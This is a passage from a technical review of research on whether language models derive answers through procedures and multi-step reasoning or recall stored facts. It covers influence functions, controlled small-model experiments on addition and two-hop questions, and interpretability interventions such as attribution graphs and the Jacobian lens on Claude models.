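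Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame approximation errors, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's weights needn't produce a matching change in its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues got a better result when they removed the documents ranked most influential from the data for fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random or by gradient similarity alone. That supports the method for fine-tuning, but they went on to apply it to pretraining, the much longer stage in which a model learns from general text. Repeating the test for pretraining would take too much computing for a model of that size.

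### Procedures and facts

Ruis and colleagues wanted to know whether models retrieve the answers to reasoning questions from their training text or apply general procedures. They studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens). Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. They chose reasoning tasks that the models got right at least 80 per cent of the time.

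If a model has learned a general procedure for slopes, documents that help with one slope question should help with the others. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one reasoning question strongly predicted its influence on others of the same kind. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning mostly showed none either, although some of the correlation between reasoning questions seemed to come from how the steps were formatted.

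Next, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 per cent. They found the answer to 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The text did contain such answers, since lower-ranked documents had answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For the questions about slopes, documents that set out the method in code or mathematics reached the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line through any two points.

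Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning combines procedures from many documents and is unlike retrieval. The slope results are good evidence for this, because the influential documents shared a formula with the question but not its numbers. The arithmetic results are weaker evidence, because "7 − 4 = 3" occurs in so many places that deleting any one document would hardly matter, even if the model had memorised the sum. Some of the factual questions were as obscure as the year the Beinecke Library opened, so a single document could matter a lot. The models may therefore rely less on individual documents for reasoning partly because simple sums are so common.

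The scores also measure how much a document influenced the probability of the whole response, including the written steps. A document could rank highly because it made the wording of a worked solution more likely, even if it had little effect on the final number. The rankings therefore don't show whether the model used the steps it wrote.

The 5 million documents were also only a sample, because ranking the entire pretraining text for one question would take roughly as much computation as pretraining itself. Ruis and colleagues admit that the opposite conclusion is therefore possible, since the models might rely for reasoning on documents so rare that the sample missed them. They think this unlikely, because the top-ranked documents were plainly relevant and the correlations vanished for most control questions. It would also be odd for a model to depend on rare documents to subtract small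 numbers. These arguments are sensible, but the researchers did not score any documents outside the sample.

They also left out fine-tuning data, arguing that fine-tuning mostly enhances abilities a model already has. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to that stage, using chains of thought written by a stronger model. To score a single sentence of reasoning, the method deletes it from the training example and recalculates the example's influence.

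### Checking the rankings against known answers

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work on pretraining, including the study of procedures, for never explicitly verifying that influential documents had the relevant properties. This is a little unfair to the study of procedures, which searched documents for answers and formulas, but nobody had retrained those models without the documents in question. Sindlinger and colleagues did this kind of retraining with much smaller GPT-2-type models, training one on a full set of text and another on the same text without the sentences that carried a certain fact or grammatical pattern. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, then looked for the removed sentences among the ten that an influence function ranked highest.

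With the best of three approximations, removed sentences made up to 86 per cent of the top ten for quantifiers after "there are", as in "There are few cars", and 30 per cent for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". For facts, they made up at most 35 per cent in one collection of text and 26 per cent in Wikipedia. All of these results are far better than chance in a pool of 5 million sentences, but an ordinary keyword search found reflexives perfectly.

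Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which is some evidence about how to continue "The boy hurt". For facts, 66 per cent of the Wikipedia model's top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connected, such as Paris without France, and only 19 per cent mentioned both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a normalisation that favours short sentences. The idea that factual answers draw on documents specific to the fact may therefore be too simple, at least for small models. The experiment used one random seed and didn't test mathematical reasoning, so it neither confirms nor refutes the result about procedures.

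Which training documents appear most influential also depends on the method used to rank them. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ranking methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or overlapping words. Methods using the same kind of information agreed moderately in their rankings, but agreement between different kinds was low and varied with the task. A claim that a model "relied on" a document therefore means little without the name of the method.

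Influence also differs from support. A document can make an answer more likely by repeating its vocabulary, without giving any reason to believe it. *DataDignity* (2026) trains models further on invented encyclopedia articles, then tests how well search methods find the documents that best support a given response. Its test set includes decoys that stay on topic but omit the facts needed for the answer. On disguised questions, a ranking model trained for the task placed the right source in the top ten more often than the best existing search method did, by an average of 13.2 percentage points. However, a document that supports an answer need not be the one that produced it, so this kind of search doesn't measure the same thing as an influence function.

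Ruis and colleagues concluded from their rankings that developers might do better to collect documents showing varied procedures than to cover every possible case. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that have most influenced a model aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides some experimental support for a related idea. It found that first training models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms improved their later training on ordinary text, code or mathematics. But abstract sequences are quite unlike a web page that explains slopes, so the result doesn't confirm that such pages taught the Command R models to calculate slopes.

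Rankings of this kind can help show whether a rule has independent support. Finding a page that supports the Vombatidae rule without mentioning wombats would show that the training text contained other grounds for the rule. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that it didn't, because such a page might rank low or lie outside the sample. So the derivation isn't necessarily a restating one, even if the only relevant document near the top of the ranking is about wombats.

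## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if some training examples were missing. If the model is small enough, researchers can train it without those examples and measure the change directly. They can also write all the training data themselves, so that they know which answers the model could have stored. Most of these experiments use arithmetic or invented people, because researchers then know the correct rule exactly.

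### A hole in the addition table

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* whether language models add numbers by applying a rule or by relying on similar sums. They called a model's reasoning case-based if its accuracy on a question depends on having trained on similar questions. The term does not imply that the model looks up old examples in a database. A model that has learned the rule should answer correctly even if it has not trained on similar questions.

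Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These 10,000 sums form a square grid. After training on a random 70 per cent of the grid, the model got all the others right. The researchers then cut out a square of 441 neighbouring sums centred on 50 + 50 and trained a fresh copy on the rest, more than 95 per cent of the grid. This copy answered correctly near the edges of the square but failed in the middle. With a square only 10 wide, accuracy returned to 100 per cent, since every missing sum now had close neighbours in the training data.

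The numbers in the square all appeared elsewhere in training, so unfamiliar symbols can't explain the failure. Similar failures occurred in addition modulo 113, base-9 addition and a simple linear formula, as well as with larger grids and the larger models Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. A perfect score on randomly chosen test questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a rule, because nearly every such question has neighbours in the training set.

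The pattern of failures changed when Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out its working digit by digit. The model got 42 + 43 right but failed on 47 + 48, which requires adding 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. Every sum with that step was in the square left out of training. Hu and colleagues count this as another failure to learn the rule. By their definition, though, a model follows a rule if it needs only a finite set of basic steps that a reasonable training set can cover. Column addition has at most 200 such steps, one for each of the 100 pairs of digits with and without a carry. The model could apparently combine the steps it knew in new ways, but it couldn't work out a missing one, as a child might by adding 1 to 8.

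Stating the rule in the prompt worked better. Hu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a short program for column addition and trained it to recite each line as it applied it, using numbers of up to five digits. It then got 91.1 per cent of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40 per cent for a copy trained on the digit-by-digit working alone. Its mistakes came from carrying out steps incorrectly, such as deleting two items from a list instead of one. The experiment tested only whether the model could apply a rule given in the prompt, not whether it could extract the rule from examples.

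Hu and colleagues controlled only the last stage of training. GPT-2 had already learned from a large amount of web text, which probably contained some sums. The hole is more surprising because that earlier training did not fill it.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Many subjects require both rules and memorised cases. An English speaker forms "jumped" from "jump" by a rule but has to remember that the past tense of "go" is "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this combination in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically.

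Each training input x is a list of d random numbers, and a hidden list of weights w⋆ defines the rule. The label y of each input is

$$y = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\dfrac{w_\star \cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\[2mm] +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

The inputs with random labels are the "facts". The learner isn't told which labels are random. Farné and colleagues measure two error rates after training. The memorisation error is the share of facts that the model labels wrongly. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs for which the model's label differs from the one given by the rule.

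The model has to memorise the random labels as well as learn the rule, whereas a statistician would normally treat such labels as noise and try to ignore them. A model that had learned only the rule, even perfectly, would get half the facts wrong, because a random label agrees with the rule only half the time. No training setting gives a linear model, which has the same form as the rule, low error on both the rule and the facts.

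Kernel machines, which compare each new input with stored training examples, can do better. In this setting the kernel K depends on a single number ρ, which is 1 when an input is compared with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs. Only two properties of the kernel affect the results:

$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0), \qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1) - K(0) - K'(0)$$

The quantity μ₁ reflects how strongly the kernel responds to slight similarities between different inputs, which is how the rule carries over to new cases. The quantity μ⋆ reflects the kernel's extra response when an input is compared with itself, which lets the model correct its answer for one training example while barely affecting its answers to others.

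Training also includes a penalty on large weights, of strength λ. A stronger penalty makes the model forget more of the facts. For a kernel machine trained on squared error, Farné and colleagues derived the penalty that gives the lowest generalisation error:

$$\lambda_{\text{opt}} = c\,\mu_1^2 - \mu_\star^2, \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

When this is negative, the best penalty approaches zero. If 10 per cent of the labels are random, c is about 0.94, so a kernel whose μ⋆² is 0.94 times its μ₁² generalises best as the penalty shrinks to zero, where it also recalls every fact. If μ⋆² is smaller, the model can learn the rule as well as it can only by failing to recall some facts, and if μ⋆² is larger, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

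With about 2.2 training examples per dimension, the balanced kernel is wrong on 20.8 per cent of new inputs. The best possible learner, which knows how the data were generated, is wrong on 20.1 per cent, so remembering every exception adds less than one percentage point to the error rate here. The kernel machine compares less well when there is much more data, because quadrupling the data then halves its error but cuts the best possible learner's error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the faster rate and still remember the facts.

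Kernel machines have fixed features, whereas neural networks learn their own. To test what difference this makes, Farné and colleagues trained image networks to tell cats from dogs on 6,144 images, 1,228 of which were photographs of cars with random labels. They kept the learned features and varied only the penalty on the final layer. With features from a four-layer network, the penalty that gave the best results on new cats and dogs still let the network reproduce every car's random label. With random, untrained features, the network with the best penalty failed to reproduce many of the cars' labels. Farné and colleagues don't explain how training produced the better features or attribute the difference to depth alone.

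The facts in this model are much simpler than those in an encyclopedia, since each is a single arbitrary label unconnected to any other. Still, the result implies that a model may both learn a rule and store thousands of individual cases, so evidence that it has done one does not rule out the other.

### Memorised errors that use the rule

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Reason to Rote* that small transformers that had learned both a rule and its exceptions didn't process them separately. They trained one from scratch on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of which had false totals, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. They chose false totals that differed from the true total (here 5485) in every digit. Another model learned about invented people and answered two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with 5 per cent of the training answers wrong.

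By step 4,000, the addition model gave the true totals for almost all the corrupted sums, even though its training data contained only false totals for them. From about step 5,000 it began giving the false totals instead, and it eventually memorised nearly all of them. It remained almost perfectly accurate on new sums.

Du and colleagues then applied the trained model's final conversion from vectors to tokens at earlier layers, a method called the *logit lens*, to see which answer ranked highest at each layer. For corrupted sums, the top candidate at layer 2 was the first digit of the true total about 50 per cent of the time and the first digit of the false total about 10 per cent of the time. At layer 3, it was the first digit of the false total almost every time. The model was still doing part of the addition and then replacing the result.

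The correct digit might have been an unused by-product, like the quotient that Darade and Thorat found. To test whether a model uses such intermediate results, Du and colleagues took the model that had learned about people and removed from its activations the directions that let probes identify the bridge entity, in this case Adam's mentor. Recalling a memorised wrong answer about Adam should not require identifying his mentor, yet the removal substantially weakened the model's recall of memorised answers, especially at layer 2. It did more harm to correct answers on new questions.

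Stored and derived answers are therefore harder to separate than the wombat example suggests. An intervention may show that an answer depends on the bridge entity even when the model hasn't derived the answer from it, because the bridge entity can also prompt the model to recall something it memorised. Du and colleagues found that these memories were spread over several parts of the input and intermediate results, so no single part worked as a key.

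Du and colleagues' models learned the rule first and the exceptions later, but this order isn't universal. In experiments on *grokking*, models memorise their training data first and generalise much later. Du and colleagues also used low rates of false answers, and they acknowledge that a model would stop generalising if enough of its training answers were wrong.

### Two facts in the prompt

The model's weights stored who Adam's mentor was and who that mentor had a crush on. If a prompt states both facts instead, the model only has to find and connect them. Results on one task don't necessarily apply to the other, because a model can fail to connect facts in its prompt or be unable to use facts stored in its weights.

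Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer to combine facts given in the prompt. Each sequence contained five chains of the form A→B, B→C, mixed together and followed by the starting symbol of one chain. The correct answer was the symbol at the end of that chain. The researchers reshuffled the symbols for every sequence, so memorising facts about a particular symbol didn't help the model.

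After about 400 training steps, the model assigned roughly equal probability to each of the five end symbols. It could distinguish end symbols from bridge symbols without following any chain, because a bridge symbol appears once after an arrow and once before one, while an end symbol appears only after an arrow. The model in effect added the symbols after arrows and subtracted those before them, which cancelled the bridge symbols and left the end symbols.

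After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100 per cent. The model now worked in three stages, one per layer.

1. Each symbol after an arrow copies the symbol before it, so B carries a record of A, and C carries a record of B.
2. The query symbol A finds the symbol that carries a record of A, which is B, and copies it.
3. The query position then finds the symbol that carries a record of B, which is C, and outputs it.

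Each stage is of little use without the others, which helps explain the sudden change. Guo and colleagues tested this with a simplified model that had one adjustable number for each stage and no means of guessing. It made no progress for about 1,000 steps and then improved suddenly. This shows that the three stages are enough to produce an abrupt jump, but it doesn't rule out other causes in the transformer, because the simplified model contained only those stages.

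Llama-2-7B behaved like the small model in its guessing phase. It could complete the inference when given one chain about invented names, such as a species, its genus and its family, but adding a second, irrelevant chain cut the probability of the right answer by about half. Guo and colleagues predicted that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to follow the links, even with more irrelevant chains than it had seen in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, and it then gave the right answer with high probability even when there were four. The result fits their three stages, but testing only the answers can't confirm that the large model uses those stages.

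Models seem to learn very slowly from general web text how to combine two stated facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Each 8-billion-weight run cost roughly $100,000. The test gave the birth years of three people and said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. It then asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, so guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

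No model reliably beat guessing. With a prompt of about 100 tokens, all the models except the 8-billion-weight transformers scored within 5 percentage points of the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Those transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt. Without the added text, every model was right at least 99 per cent of the time when asked for a birth year that the prompt stated directly, so the difficulty was in following a link to a fact rather than finding it. Changing the wording, or using cities and colleges in place of birth years, made no real difference.

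These were base models, which had finished pretraining but had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions or reason in writing. The result concerns what that amount of web text had taught them, and current assistants receive a great deal of further training. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, partly because skills still missing when pretraining ends can be hard to add later. The Llama-2 result suggests that this skill may not be so hard to add, since 1,000 examples were enough, but Llama-2 could already follow a chain when there was only one.

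### Two facts in the weights

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* covers the harder case, in which the prompt gives only the question. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world, with 20 randomly chosen relations for each entity. Training included every individual fact, but only some of the facts were also used in two-hop questions. The researchers then tested the model on four kinds of new two-hop question.

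| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in two-hop training | Appeared in two-hop training | Rose to 100 per cent after long training |
| Appeared only on its own | Appeared in two-hop training | Improved later, and only partly |
| Appeared in two-hop training | Appeared only on its own | Stayed near chance |
| Appeared only on its own | Appeared only on its own | Stayed near chance |

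The second fact made the difference. The model knew all the individual facts but still failed. The researchers attribute this to its layers performing different functions.

Suppose the model has learned that the capital of Texas is Austin, but only as a separate fact, never as part of a two-hop question. When the input is "Texas, capital", the lower layers find Austin and the upper layers convert its vector into an output. When the input is "Dallas, state, capital", the lower layers find Texas, so the upper layers must look up its capital. They have learned to do this only for facts that were the second step of a two-hop training question.

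Several experiments support this account. From layer 5 onwards, a simple linear map predicted the model's final vector almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers had more left to compute. Another experiment replaced the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, this usually spoiled the answer. Later, the model could use the replacement, and its accuracy on new questions rose at the same time. It had apparently learned to represent a bridge entity such as Texas in the same way whether the question started from Dallas or Houston.

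The best evidence comes from repairing the fault. The researchers trained only the upper layers on the neglected facts, presenting each fact as a pair of internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions improved substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions. They also built a looped model, which passes its vectors through the same four layers twice, so the weights that look up Texas from Dallas can then look up Austin from Texas. This model generalised to all four kinds of question.

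Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models only on individual facts, with no two-hop questions, and the models failed to combine the facts. The researchers argue that a model cannot learn from such training that Texas as an answer and Texas as part of a question are the same thing. So they added examples in which the input and the correct output are the same bridge entity, such as "Texas → Texas". With this *identity bridge*, models began to answer two-hop questions that they had never trained on.

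Lin and colleagues proved this for a one-layer model that adds up the scores each input token gives to each possible output. If training includes the identity examples and a large enough set of entities, the correct answer to every two-hop question gets the highest score, but without the identity examples it never does. The proof applies when each subject has only one possible two-hop answer. It relies on the known tendency of gradient descent in such models towards score tables with a small *nuclear norm*. This is the sum of the table's singular values, and it tends to be small when the rows share the same pattern.

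A two-by-two table gives the idea. The rows are the inputs Dallas and Texas, the columns are the outputs Texas and Austin, and to keep things simple every trained score is exactly 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Training sets three of the scores. "Dallas is in Texas" gives the top left, "the capital of Texas is Austin" the bottom right, and "Texas → Texas" the bottom left. No example mentions Dallas and Austin together, so their score x is free. The square of the nuclear norm of a two-by-two table is the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant, which here is

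$$3 + x^2 + 2\,|1-x|$$

This equals 5 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 when x is 1, so the preference for a small norm creates a link from Dallas to Austin. Without the identity example, the bottom-left score is also free. The squared norm is then 4 when both free scores are 0, and raising x does not lower it.

This model gives the right answer without taking two steps. It has learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which Lin and colleagues call a shortcut. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would be a sound derivation of its answer but not a faithful one. The facts about Texas shaped the weights during training, but the model doesn't look up Texas when asked about Dallas.

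Direct associations work less well when a subject has several possible answers. A one-layer model that only adds scores can't make the effect of one word depend on another, so it has trouble picking the answer that fits the relation in the question. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of relations per subject from one to nine, accuracy fell at a similar rate for the one-layer model and a standard GPT-2. It also fell for models built like the more recent Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. This similarity suggests that the larger networks rely on direct associations in much the same way, though two different mechanisms could also lose accuracy at a similar rate.

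Starting with smaller random weights, or penalising large weights more heavily, recovered much of the accuracy. In those models, the internal vector for "the state that contains Dallas" also moved close to the vector for "Texas", as one would expect if the model computes the bridge entity. The same training facts can therefore lead to either mechanism, depending on how the weights are initialised and penalised.

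### From small models to large ones

With small models, researchers can change one thing and hold everything else fixed. When a model fails without "Texas → Texas" in its training data and succeeds with it, the added data is almost certainly the cause. Such experiments show that a particular kind of training can produce a particular mechanism, or sometimes that it can't.

Some findings have also been found to hold in larger models. Hu and colleagues found their holes at a scale of 7 billion weights, and Guo and colleagues correctly predicted how Llama-2 would respond to fine-tuning. Experiments on models with fewer than 100 million weights, trained on synthetic tasks, also correctly predicted which architecture changes would help Allen-Zhu's much larger models.

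A large model trained on ordinary text may lack a skill that a small model learned from synthetic data. In Allen-Zhu's synthetic experiments, a small transformer with extra connections between neighbouring tokens quickly became almost perfect at retrieving facts through several links, because its training data contained many examples of the task. Models with 8 billion weights could barely follow one link after training on a trillion tokens of web text.

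Failures in small models may not carry over to large pretrained ones either. The proof that models can't combine separately learned facts assumes that nothing in training resembles "Texas → Texas". But ordinary text contains plenty of repetition, and pretrained models can copy a word on request. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest that pretraining supplies something like an identity bridge. A mechanism found in a small model is best treated as a hypothesis to test in large ones. Researchers have found bridge entities inside large pretrained models.

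### Further training of existing models

Researchers can add to the training data of a large commercial model, though they can't rewrite it. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on individual facts and then asked two-hop questions about them. They also tried prompts that left out the middle step, such as "the novel was born in the city of", where the full question would ask about the novel's author. Fine-tuning made the correct city much more likely after the shortened prompt when the model had learned to answer the full question, but only slightly more likely when the model still got the full question wrong.

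They conclude that the models had formed a direct link from novel to city. But a model may instead process a garbled prompt about a novel's birthplace as a question about the author's birthplace. It could then reach the city through the author, and the probability of the city would still rise.

In *out-of-context reasoning*, a model's answers reflect consequences of its training data that no training document states and the prompt doesn't supply. In 2024, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris, and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. No single distance identifies Paris, so the model had in some sense combined them.

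In 2025, Wang, Engels and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for many cases where a model seems to derive its answers from scattered evidence. They found that fine-tuning had in effect added the same vector to the model's activations for every input, which pushed all its answers towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly produced the same kind of generalisation.

For instance, a constant push could make a model both choose risky gambles and describe itself as bold. The model would not infer either answer from the other, so a rationale that presented the self-description as a conclusion from past choices would be unfaithful. Training would have combined the evidence, as many examples pushed the weights in the same direction, before anybody asked the question.

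Grammar provides a test with a known rule. The German word for "the" depends on the noun's gender, number and case, but the same form can serve several combinations. For example, "der" goes with a masculine subject and also with a feminine indirect object. A model could work out gender and case and then choose the form, or it could rely on remembered associations between articles and nouns or phrases. Both methods would produce mostly correct German. A January 2026 study of German articles found that language models only partly follow the rule, so correct grammar, like correct addition, can come from a mixture of the two methods.

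## Interventions inside language models as they answer

Researchers can change what a language model computes about Texas while it answers a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" If the model identifies the state as Texas before answering "Austin", replacing Texas with California at that step should make it answer "Sacramento". This test doesn't require retraining the model without the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which would be difficult for a large commercial model.

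### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". To replace the model's representation of Texas, they first had to find it among the model's activations. This is difficult because a single MLP unit typically responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have units.

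They therefore worked with a stand-in for the model, using a four-step method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*.

1. Researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. Its units, called *features*, are mostly inactive at any moment, and many of them respond to a single recognisable concept. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.
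2. They run the prompt through the stand-in. It copies the attention patterns of the original model, and error terms make up any remaining difference between the two.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output, and discard the weak links. The result is an *attribution graph*, with features as its nodes and their effects on one another as its edges.
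4. They group features with related meanings by hand, for example all the features for Texas.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. Together these raised the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a route from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performed genuine two-step reasoning alongside "shortcut" reasoning.

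Since the graph describes the stand-in, the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

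This replacement is better evidence of two-step reasoning than a removal would be, because Du and colleagues found that removing the bridge entity can damage even a memorised answer. A memorised answer about Dallas would be "Austin", so to produce "Sacramento" the model must have been able to find the capital of whichever state was active.

The direct route may still contribute to the answer even when replacing Texas with California changes it. Suppose that the route through Texas adds 3 to the score for Austin and the direct route adds 1. After the replacement, Sacramento scores 3 and Austin scores 1, so the answer changes. If a researcher deleted Texas without replacing it, Austin would still win with a score of 1, and Texas would look irrelevant. Whether the answer changes therefore doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes. The result also depends on the strength of the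 intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values, and when they substituted places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

Some of Lindsey and colleagues' checks on intermediate features were also weaker than they look. The technique holds activations at altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. They acknowledge this and rely mainly on changes in the model's output. They say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples are successes that still capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In another example from the paper, the model worked backwards from a hinted answer. The Dallas graph is therefore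 good evidence that a commercial model can take both steps internally, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler way to find concepts like Texas that doesn't require training a stand-in. For each activation, they calculate which words the model would be more likely to say, immediately or later in the text, if that activation were slightly stronger.

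The calculation uses a *Jacobian*, a table of the rates at which each number in one vector changes as each number in another increases. Let h_{ℓ,t} be the running vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_{final,t′} the vector after the last layer at position t′. The lens for layer ℓ uses the average Jacobian

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

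The average covers 1,000 passages, every starting position t and every position t′ from t onwards. The Jacobian for a single passage would mix the model's general tendency to say "spider" with the role spiders happened to play in that passage. Averaging is meant to isolate the general tendency.

To read an activation, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with this one table and then converts the result into token probabilities in the usual way:

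$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens that Du and colleagues used. The Jacobian lens gives readable results in earlier layers, where the vectors are not yet in the form the output requires, but its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

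Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

They then swapped the spider for an ant. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the activations associated with one token. Let v_s and v_t be the directions for "spider" and "ant", and let V be the matrix with these two columns. The swap is

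$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Multiplying h by V†, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the coordinates c, which are the amounts of the two directions that together best approximate h. The operation σ then swaps these two coordinates.

For example, in three dimensions, let the spider direction be (1, 0, 0), the ant direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation (5.6, 0.8, 7). The activation contains 5 units of spider, 1 unit of ant and a remainder of (0, 0, 7) that lies outside the two directions. After the swap, it contains 1 unit of spider, 5 units of ant and the same remainder, which add up to (4, 4, 7).

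When Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every position in the prompt, the model answered "6". They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, replacing each bridge entity with a random one of the same type. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap may have changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared it with swapping the answers themselves, starting at different layers. Swapping the bridge entities took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model used the bridge entity before computing the answer.

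They also built a vector for each bridge entity without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged activations from prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the entities. They split each vector into a combination of 25 lens directions, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 two-hop prompts, swapping only the lens part produced the predicted answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6 per cent when they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values so that it couldn't act through them.

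So most of the information a probe might read was in the part that mattered less for the answer. Lens directions have some built-in advantage in this comparison, because the method selects directions that affect what the model says. But the method selects the direction for "China" because it makes the model say "China", which doesn't explain why swapping it in should make the model say "Beijing".

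Opus 4.5 correctly answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, a calculation with two intermediate steps. At the last position in the prompt, the lens ranked 21 highest at first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only in the final layers. Replacing activations at various depths confirmed that the same layers mattered for the calculation.

### One concept, several questions

A model that has learned a general way to find a country's capital should apply it to any country it represents, and the same representation should serve questions about language or currency. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, describes a test of this. The same replacement of France with China inside the model changed its answers to four questions, about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

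Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. The right new answer came top in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers some other way, or the lens directions for number words don't match its internal representation of them. The France and China example comes from the category that worked best, so it is a poor guide to how widely models share one representation among different questions.

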